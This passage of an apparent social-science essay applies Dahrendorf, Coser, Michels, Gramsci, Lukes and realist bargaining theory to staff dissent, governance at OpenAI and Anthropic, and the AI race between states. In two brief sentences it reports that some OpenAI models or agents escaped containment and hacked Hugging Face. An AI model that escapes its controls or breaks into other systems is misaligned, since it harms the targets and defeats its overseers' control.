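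In November 2023, OpenAI's employees revolted against the board of the non-profit that controlled the company. The board had dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board. The old board had the legal right to dismiss him, but many employees were personally loyal to him, and employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Weber would have recognised both motives, because he thought that a staff's solidarity with its ruler ultimately rested on the fear of losing pay and honour.

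Dahrendorf's theory has trouble explaining why employees fought to bring back Altman, the man who gave them orders. Dahrendorf could reply that the board held authority and Altman was its subordinate. But if the theory lets us decide after the event who held authority, it could explain any outcome.

By 2026 many researchers were opposing their executives. Over 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 at OpenAI alone in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then gathered to discuss what to do, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI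 of gambling with people's lives. Researchers at several developers began to organise in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman soon agreed.

Staff also objected when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pledged $50 million of his own money to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. Lovely (2026) published internal messages about the donation in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. According to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), the messages show employees warning that the donation was damaging the company's reputation and could drive talent to Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman then told staff he had no plans to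 pay the second half. The group still had his first $25 million and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

Researchers' influence on company policy is harder to judge. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But public opinion was also turning against the industry and safety incidents were drawing more scrutiny, so executives might have moved anyway. Brockman's donation is better evidence of staff power, because it was his own money and he had already promised it.

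At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They replied in an open letter that they had followed the company's working norms and were not the source of a recent leak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports their claim that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Whoever is right, scarce skills evidently do not protect every researcher, since a company can dismiss three people even if it could not withstand losing hundreds.

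Reis proposed in 2025 that researchers should work with AI staff to design tools and practices that help the staff reflect on their part in world politics and resist if they see fit. She reasoned that governments often gain from powerful companies and so have little incentive to restrain them. The proposal covers researchers and engineers but leaves out people who label data or moderate content. By 2026, many of the staff had signed several open letters but had no secure way to press their demands, so lack of reflection was hardly the main obstacle.

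Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) is more practical. American law already protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. The essay argues that top researchers hardly need this protection, since companies could not easily replace a dozen of them. It also suggests that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to refuse the same dangerous work, so that neither company would have to fear the other racing ahead. The companies would risk an antitrust case if they made such a deal themselves. The essay concedes that some agreements of this kind may be borderline legal.

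Another difficulty with the plan involves authority at work, which Dahrendorf saw as the source of class conflict. The National Labor Relations Act does not cover supervisors. The senior researchers with the most leverage often direct other people's work, so they may have the least legal protection.

### Marx's special case

Dahrendorf thought that Marx had described a real but unusual situation in which four conditions held at once. Workers could not rise into the ruling group, the same people held authority and wealth, industrial and political conflict set the same groups against each other, and nobody had an effective means of regulating either conflict. Marx built these conditions into his idea of class, but Dahrendorf took them out and treated them as varying from one society to another. Each can therefore be checked separately for AI as of December 2026.

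Mobility is high among researchers at AI developers, who can change employers or become employers. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Outsiders have much less chance of becoming employers, because training a leading model costs more than almost any newcomer can raise. The first condition, low mobility, therefore does not hold for researchers but comes closer to holding for everyone else.

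The second condition holds only in part. Authority and wealth go together at the top and bottom of the industry, but not among elite researchers. Zuckerberg has both at Meta, and data labelers have neither. Curi reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, so some researchers who take orders are richer than most people who give them.

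The third condition holds much less than it did in Marx's day. In early capitalism, the people who ran industry also ran the state, in person or through relatives and agents, and most workers had no vote. AI executives do have political influence. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that Brockman, besides funding Leading the Future, signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group another $50 million. But a rival group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes Leading the Future, and both AI staff and the public can vote. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic also suggests that the same people don't control both government and industry.

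The fourth condition comes closest to holding inside the companies. Most staff at the leading American developers have no union that bargains for them, and the three researchers OpenAI fired had no neutral arbitrator to turn to. They addressed their letter to OpenAI's own oversight bodies. A spokesperson had told Curi that debate inside the company was a good thing, but employees could not learn from that which kinds of dissent could cost them their jobs. Outside the companies the condition fails, because people who object to what developers do can turn to courts, legislatures and elections.

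Dahrendorf's theory implies that conflicts inside AI companies should be abrupt but not very deep. People who can leave for a better job have less reason to stake everything on one dispute, but without an accepted procedure for settling it, a quarrel can quickly turn into leaks, dismissals or a threatened walkout. OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this quite well. Most of the board was gone within days, while the non-profit stayed formally in charge of the company.

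### Outside enemies and cross-cutting disputes

Simmel observed that a group in conflict with outsiders becomes more united and less tolerant of dissent. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Coser added that this happens only if the members already think the group worth preserving and see the threat as shared. Otherwise the threat may divide them, as the German attack in 1940 divided France while uniting Britain.

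American executives worry that Chinese developers will overtake them if they slow down. Yet dissent inside their companies rose sharply in 2026, even as Chinese models became more competitive, which suggests that the rivalry did not unite the companies internally. Coser's condition may explain why. Many of the researchers who protested saw the technology itself as the main threat, and they shared that fear with colleagues at rival firms.

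Coser also argued that a society with many disputes is safer if they cut across one another, because opponents on one issue will need each other as allies on the next. AI has so far divided Americans in this way. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative senator Josh Hawley have both called for investigations, and OpenAI researchers have sided with Anthropic researchers against their own management. This protection would weaken if the Democratic and Republican parties took opposite sides on AI.

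Small quarrels can also work as a safety valve. Coser thought groups that suppress them store up resentment and have worse conflicts later. Wang and her colleagues fear that their dismissal has made others at OpenAI afraid to speak. If they and Coser are right, the company should see fewer open complaints but more leaks and sudden resignations.

### The charge of circularity

Critics have called Dahrendorf's account circular. He defined classes by their relation to authority and then explained class conflict by authority, so he was bound to find classes wherever some people had authority over others. Rex similarly complained that Dahrendorf worked out what would follow from certain assumptions and then wrote as though they were true. For example, Dahrendorf went from the existence of passive shareholders to discussing companies in which ownership and control had almost no connection. Meta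 supports Rex's objection, since its founder controls the company through his votes as a shareholder. David Binns (1977), in *Ralf Dahrendorf*, objected that the primacy of authority was a metaphysical assumption.

Dahrendorf conceded part of this, as the first section described. But he insisted that the claim "classes exist because authority is unequal" is more than a definition, since somebody first has to find the unequal authority. This defence is weak, because he also thought that every modern society had unequal authority. The four conditions gave him a better defence, because they lead to claims that could turn out to be false, such as that disputes are more intense in companies whose staff cannot easily leave.

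The claim that authority itself causes the conflict remains unproven. Safety researchers and executives might disagree just as sharply about the dangers of AI if neither could give the other orders. Researchers could test the claim by comparing these disputes with those among academics who study the same dangers but have no boss in common.

In *Conflict Sociology* (1975), Randall Collins tried to make conflict theory as a whole easier to test, with hundreds of propositions about how one thing varies with another. According to one group of these, people identify more with their organisation's ideals the more they give orders, and the more they take orders, the more they distrust those ideals and work for the pay. AI companies seem at first to contradict this. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired wrote that its mission had been central to their lives, and they appealed to that mission against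 the management.

Collins could answer that such researchers take few direct orders in their daily work. If so, closely supervised data labellers should care much less about a developer's mission than its researchers do. A survey that found both groups equally devoted to the mission would count against him.

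## Rule by elites and how they win consent

Dahrendorf expected people who take orders to organise against those who give them. The elite theorists, who used "elite" to mean the small group that holds the top positions in business, government or the military, thought such organising would change very little, because whoever organises the many soon becomes another small group that rules them. Their theory gives little reason to hope that a charitable mission or a board of trustees will restrain AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both test cases. It doesn't explain why the many put up with being ruled. The Italian Communist Antonio Gramsci gave the best-known answer, that the ruled come to share ideas that suit their rulers.

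### Why a few people rule

In *The Ruling Class* (1896), the Sicilian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that a small, organized group can defeat a far larger, unorganized one because it can deal with the larger group's members one at a time. This advantage grows with the size of the population, since larger groups find it harder to coordinate. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but they have no way to bargain jointly with OpenAI, and each user can only stop using the product.

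Mosca also thought that every ruling minority justifies itself by some principle its subjects accept, such as divine right or the will of the people. He called this principle the political formula and thought it was more than a trick, because people want to feel that they obey a principle and not just superior force. AI developers also have a political formula, which is the promise to benefit humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes this promise from the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

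The economist Vilfredo Pareto was interested in how elites lose power. He thought that an elite survives by admitting able people from below and by staying willing to use force. "Foxes" rule by cunning and persuasion, and when they become unwilling to fight, they are overthrown by "lions", who will use force. The lions then need clever administrators, so foxes gradually regain power. Pareto called this cycle the circulation of elites. AI executives are nearly all foxes, which suggests that they have more to fear from officials with police and soldiers than from their customers. But the two types are defined so loosely that a historian can find one or the other behind almost any change of regime.

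Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, blames instability on a surplus of people competing for elite positions. In *End Times* (2023), he compares elite politics to a game of musical chairs in which players keep joining but nobody adds chairs. The losers have education, money and contacts, and some of them lead discontented ordinary people against the establishment. In 2010 Turchin predicted that American politics would become more unstable by about 2020, as it did, but one successful forecast is weak evidence for a theory of history. AI could add to the surplus if law firms give models the junior work that trains future partners. Within the AI industry, investors have so far created more elite positions by funding new companies. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, like Anthropic's founders before them, left OpenAI to start companies.

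Mills explained the unity of the American elite partly by how easily its members swap jobs. A general who joins a company's board, or a banker who runs a government department, learns to see things as the people there do. Paul Christiano has moved between top AI posts in this way. He led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, was among the first trustees Anthropic named to its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board. But Christiano is known for warning that AI could end in catastrophe, so people who move between such posts do not always share the same outlook. Their shared employers are only a reason to look for evidence that they act together, which Mills's theory requires.

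Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disappointed socialist, developed the theory that bears most directly on companies with a mission. In *Political Parties* (1911) he asked why a few officials ran Germany's Social Democratic Party even though it preached equality. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything in meetings, so it hires full-time staff. The staff learn to handle the money, the negotiations and the party newspapers, while most members are busy and glad to have someone lead them. Soon nobody else can do the leaders' jobs. The leaders have salaries and standing to lose, so they protect the organisation even at the expense of its cause. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

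Michels's law has at least one good exception. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two permanent parties regularly voted each other out of office. Leaders who lost could return to printing without losing much pay or respect, so they had less reason to cling to their posts. To escape the law, a company would presumably need a similar organised opposition, with its own information and the means to remove the leaders.

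### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI started as a nonprofit but soon needed far more money than donors would give. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes how it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. The deal capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. In late 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company.

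OpenAI's nonprofit directors had legal control throughout, but the staff revolt of 2023 forced them to take Altman back. Michels can explain the revolt more easily than Dahrendorf can, because Michels thought that members feel grateful to leaders who have made an organisation successful and cannot imagine replacing them.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He pointed out in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety are gone and leading safety-minded researchers have left. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter found only one earlier company with guardians who could override its investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the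 brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the firm's Israeli licensee, but a year later Unilever overruled them and gave the licensee its rights permanently.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped the idea in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* lists former employees, labour groups and Elon Musk among the plan's opponents. Under a settlement in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the stock.

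The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can stop the release of a model, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers another concession the most important, which is that the directors must decide questions of safety or security based only on the mission, not on the cost to stockholders.

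The weakness in these powers is that most of the people who exercise them also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published in October 2026, found exactly two out of 11. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano, who was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. If the Foundation ever wants to overrule the company's board, its other nine directors will have to overrule a board they sit on. Kolter and Christiano might become an opposition like the one in the printers' union, but they are not one yet.

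So far the Foundation has been more visible in appointing directors than in restraining the company. According to the scorecard, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Foundation also gets richer as OpenAI does. It is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Fried is probably right that OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement matters less than critics suggest, since the Foundation's veto does not depend on the word.

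Michels predicted the result better than the cause. He blamed officials' attachment to their posts, whereas at OpenAI the cause was mainly the need for capital. According to Fried, nobody ever thought the structure was the best one possible, and each version was what OpenAI could manage given its need for funds. Mosca's political formula also had some force. The attorneys general could extract concessions because OpenAI had promised, as a charity, to serve the public. They have no such hold over Google, which was never a charity.

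### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and could choose their own company's structure more freely. In 2023 Anthropic explained that it had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because directors of an ordinary company answer only to stockholders, while many of AI's harms and benefits will fall on people who have no contract with the company. A special share lets the Trust's five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they elect was to grow in stages, and when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority.

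NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but the directors they elect could. The trustees have no say in daily business and choose their own successors.

Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, filed in October 2026, also give its seven co-founders a lot of power. They will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This claim fits Michels's view that leaders everywhere come to regard themselves as indispensable. Each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote all other shareholders on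 these matters in a company that expects to be worth about $1.5 trillion.

This arrangement shields the company from impatient investors, but it also shields the founders from nearly everyone except the Trust. A large enough majority of stockholders can change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried approves of this "kill switch" because trustees who fear removal will not go too far. It may restrain reckless trustees, but it could also make the Trust useless on the rare occasions it exists for, when the public's interest and the investors' diverge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, whom the Trust is supposed to watch, to overrule it by acting together. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little special competence in AI safety.

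The Trust's main achievement so far is the board majority. Fried calls the arrangement untested, and it will remain untested until the Trust's directors hold back a profitable model despite opposition from Amodei and the shareholders, and keep their seats afterwards.

Lévesque has already concluded that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. This is too sweeping, since Anthropic risked government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. But Google is the right comparison because it is an ordinary for-profit corporation. If OpenAI and Anthropic behave just as Google does over the next few years, their guardians will have served mainly to make the companies look trustworthy.

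### Hegemony and the three dimensions of power

Gramsci led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's police arrested him in 1926. In his *Prison Notebooks*, he asked why workers in Western Europe had not carried out a revolution like Russia's. He argued that little besides the state upheld the old order in Russia, so revolutionaries could overthrow it by seizing the state. In the West, schools, churches and newspapers had taught people to regard the existing order as common sense, and the government rarely had to use troops. Gramsci called such rule by consent hegemony. To maintain it, rulers need propaganda but also have to make real concessions, though never ones that would end their rule.

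Bahrami (2025) coined "AIgemony" for a form of hegemony in which people supply the data that an AI system runs on without noticing that it gives others power over them. Bahrami adds that this kind of hegemony is unstable and does not automatically benefit the elite. The caution is sensible, but it makes the idea harder to test.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British sociologist Steven Lukes offered a more precise scheme with three dimensions of power: winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping wants. Political scientists had mostly studied power by asking who wins open disagreements, such as a city council vote on a smoke ordinance. Their critics replied that a steel company opposed to the ordinance does even better if the council never votes on it. Lukes thought both sides had missed the most effective use of power, which is to shape what people want, so that residents do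 not ask for clean air.

One of Lukes's examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson. East Chicago, in Indiana, regulated air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, which US Steel had built, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to lobby in Gary, since everyone could guess what it might do if the city acted.

It is hard to observe whether the powerful have shaped what people want, because a contented person and a successfully manipulated one look the same. John Gaventa tried to tell them apart in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A company based in London owned most of the land and paid very little tax on it, while many residents were poor, and for long periods hardly anyone complained. Gaventa looked at what happened when the company or corrupt union bosses lost some of their control. Residents began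 to make demands about land, taxes and mining, though they should have carried on as before if they had been content. He also found that the quiet periods tended to follow defeats, and concluded that people who lose often enough stop expecting anything and eventually stop making demands.

The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott, who lived in a Malaysian village in the late 1970s, had a simpler explanation for this kind of silence. The poor villagers he knew mocked the rich in private but stayed polite in public, because they could lose their livelihoods if they defied them openly. Gaventa's miners may also have known what they wanted. His evidence that their silence did not mean they were content is strong, but the evidence that anyone had changed what they wanted is weaker.

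### Inevitability, China and the experts

AI developers would benefit if everyone accepted three common claims: that nobody can stop AI, that the race with China leaves America no choice, and that developers are the right people to judge whether their models are safe. The fact that executives make these claims proves little, because a claim can suit somebody and still be true. A theorist of hegemony has to show that other people accepted the claims because of the executives' influence, and that this removed some option from consideration.

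*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines AI leaders' writing for signs of the "doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. From a list of 19 executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina then labeled individual sentences and subtracted a weighted count of those that challenge the doctrine from a weighted count of those that support it. For example, if a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, the rate is three per thousand words. Sentences of this kind count double, so they add six points to the score.

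Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Thirteen admitted some risk, then justified it or proposed a technical fix. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, admitted none. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, but the leaders were far from unanimous, and a 2023 text by Amodei scored heavily against the doctrine.

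Two texts per person are too few to establish a trend, as Pérez-Urbina partly concedes. A bigger problem is that the scoring counts a reasoned rebuttal of a criticism as support for the doctrine, so an executive who answered a bad criticism well would look more like a believer. Pérez-Urbina also deliberately made no claim about the effect on readers, though a theory of hegemony depends most on that effect.

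Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Guided by Lukes's idea of shaped interests, Leach looked for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

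Some of the examples are persuasive. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Blumenthal also said he did not think a pause in development was going to happen. If the chairman considers a pause impossible, its opponents don't have to defeat it in a vote.

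Other examples do not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach's count of ten industry representatives also seems to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with industry ties who have both pressed for regulation. The senators were also less passive than the study suggests. Altman proposed at the first hearing that a federal agency should license powerful models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for such an agency, which Congress never enacted. The witness list is better evidence of agenda-setting, because it included three representatives of the media business but no trade union.

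By late 2026 the inevitability claim had lost some of its most important supporters, since Amodei and Altman had both called for slower progress, but the claim that rivals leave no choice survived. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to competitors if it fails to build AI that improves AI. This may be true. In Marx's account, competition forced manufacturers to buy the new machine whatever they believed, without anyone needing to deceive them.

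The claim about expertise is also partly true. Developers know their models best, but partly because they decide what outsiders may see. A regulator who must ask OpenAI for evidence depends on OpenAI even if the regulator distrusts what the company says. Lukes would call this control of the agenda, which works without changing what anyone wants.

### A public that is not persuaded

Opinion polls suggest that developers have not won the public's consent. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought that AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a Quinnipiac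 poll in September 2026, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results follow years of speeches about shared prosperity, so they count against the theory that elites can shape what people want.

A defender of the theory can answer that the public suffers from false consciousness, the Marxist term for beliefs that hide people's real interests from them. Fear of extinction, for example, might help the companies by making their products seem all-powerful. But if optimistic and pessimistic polls both count as proof of manipulation, no poll can refute the theory. Geiger's objection to "true" interests also applies.

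A researcher could use Gaventa's method to compare towns where a data centre pays most of the local taxes with similar towns that have none, and see whether residents' opinions change when the company leaves. If their opinions stayed the same, the company had probably not shaped them.

A more modest version of the hegemony thesis is consistent with the polls. People may think that AI is moving too fast and also that nothing can be done about it. Gramsci noticed that people often hold contradictory beliefs and end up doing nothing, and resignation serves those in power almost as well as approval. Pollsters could test this by asking the 64 per cent whether any government could slow AI down. If most said yes, the public would not have accepted the claim that AI is inevitable, and there would have to be another reason why developers still have so much freedom, perhaps campaign money and lobbying,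 or voters who care more about other things. If most said no, the result would support Gramsci's account, and the support would be stronger if they changed their minds after hearing how a slowdown might work.

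## States as rivals with no authority above them

Even a government whose voters wanted AI to slow down would have to consider what other governments would do in the meantime. Realists think this concern dominates relations between states because of anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. If a state breaks a treaty on AI, no court can force it to comply, so the other signatories have only whatever pressure they can apply themselves. Realists conclude that the strongest states will control advanced AI, and that no state can safely let a rival get far ahead.

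### From persons to states

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave three causes of quarrel among people without a government. Competition makes them attack for gain, distrust makes them attack for safety, and concern for reputation makes them attack over trifles such as a smile or a difference of opinion. Distrust matters most to realists because it can lead even people who would rather live quietly to fight. A farmer with good land may attack his neighbours because he fears they will band together to take it.

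This argument depends on rough equality. Hobbes pointed out that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of allies, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. His remedy was a sovereign who could frighten everyone into keeping their agreements. Sovereigns had no such power above them, and he described them as "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. Yet he did not propose a world sovereign. He thought the rivalry between kings caused much less misery than life without any government, because kings who arm against each other also protect their subjects' work.

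States are less equal in power than people are, though nuclear weapons have made them more equal. North Korea is poor, but no rich country can attack it without risking its own cities. A large enough lead in AI might remove that protection. If one state could disarm all the others, it would become the authority that international politics lacks, and the others would have no way to make it keep its promises.

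### What realists expect

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes them very hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so engineers can repair them, can find the same flaws in a rival's.

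In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets because military and civilian AI often look identical. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. That would help only if each state believed that its rivals were not also doing military work on their civilian machines.

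Kenneth Waltz built a general theory on anarchy in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states tend to balance against the strongest among them by building up their own forces or making alliances. A balance can form without any state aiming for it, just as competition can lower prices without any shopkeeper aiming for low prices. Applied to AI, this means that an American lead should drive China to invest more and might even push some American allies to develop their own models. But after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no coalition formed against the United States for many years. Waltz answered that a new balance would come, though his theory could not predict when. That answer is particularly weak for AI, because a state with a big enough lead might be able to stop the others from catching up.

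John Mearsheimer thinks states seek more than a balance of power. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that no state can know what its rivals will want in ten years or how much power will be enough to stop them, so a great power should try to dominate its own region and prevent any rival from dominating another region. On this view, an American government with a lead in AI would use it to pull further ahead, whichever party was in office. Waltz considered such ambition self-defeating because it provokes other states to ally against the state pursuing it.

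A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, proposed in 1958, reverses Waltz's view of equality. He thought peace was most secure when one state, satisfied with the existing order, was far stronger than the rest, and war most likely when a dissatisfied challenger caught up. Beşen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication Channels*, adapts the theory to data and argues that a leading state loses strength when foreign companies gain control of its citizens' data, as the United States feared with TikTok. Data is only loosely comparable to older sources of power such as territory, because a country still has its data after someone else copies it.

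Realists disagree about what would happen if Chinese models caught up with American ones. Waltz would expect two well-matched powers to be cautious, while Organski would expect the most dangerous years of their rivalry. A long peace at parity would be evidence against Organski's view, although nuclear weapons might be the reason for it.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

Fear and rivalry explain why states arm, but not why they would fight over something they could divide. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) compares such states to two people who have to split $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would be better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

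More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's losses from fighting, as fractions of the prize's value. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range always exists because war destroys something the two sides could have shared. Fearon assumed that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem indivisible, but a state can usually compensate a rival with money or a concession on another matter. Being first to build the most powerful AI may also seem indivisible, but two governments could in principle share access to that AI.

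One reason bargaining can still fail is that each side has secrets and a motive to bluff. If both sides are certain of winning a $100 prize in a fight that would cost each of them $20, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of the prize can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare attack. Japan knew its army was better than the Russians thought, but they had no reason to believe Japan if it told them so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

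A state with an AI-designed cyberweapon would be in Japan's position. To prove it can shut down a rival's power grid, it may have to reveal the software flaw it would exploit, which the rival would then fix. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that such uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is the main danger on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Kreps therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one.

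Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it grows stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and the dispute led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Any state that becomes stronger, whatever its leader's character, has a reason to ask for better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones.

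### A rival that will soon be stronger

Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole series is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Fighting a war takes 0.1 from each side, and the winner keeps the entire prize from then on. B has a 0.4 chance of winning a war this year but will have only a 0.1 chance in any later year, because A is about to gain a lasting lead in AI.

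If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year, A could get 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 by fighting, so it will not accept less. That leaves at most 10 − 8.9 = 1.1 for B, worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 to B, about half as much as war, so B attacks.

This calculation uses a general limit that Powell (2006) derived in *War as a Commitment Problem*. B does slightly worse in Fearon's version, in which A makes all the demands and concedes only what B could get by fighting. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 to B.

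Both sides would prefer a permanent split, in which A takes 0.6 of the prize every year and B takes 0.4, to a war now. The split would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and the war 5.9 and 3.9. But B knows that by next year A could get 8.9 by fighting, and so would demand more. Fearon emphasised that B goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and need not fear an attack. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, which the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the oil market, though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

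The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If B's chance fell from 0.4 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.03 a year, A could use each year's prize to compensate B for that year's drop, and B would have no reason to attack. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars that seem to have other causes, including those in which both sides gain by striking first.

This result implies that the risk of war over AI depends partly on how fast AI advances. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* described China as only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, while progress came at a pace that other countries could absorb. Such a gap gives little reason for war. It becomes dangerous if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up so much that six months is enough to leave a rival helpless. The result also weakens Kreps's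 case for a faster race. Speed may shorten the period in which states have to guess each other's strength, but it leaves less time to compensate a state that is falling behind.

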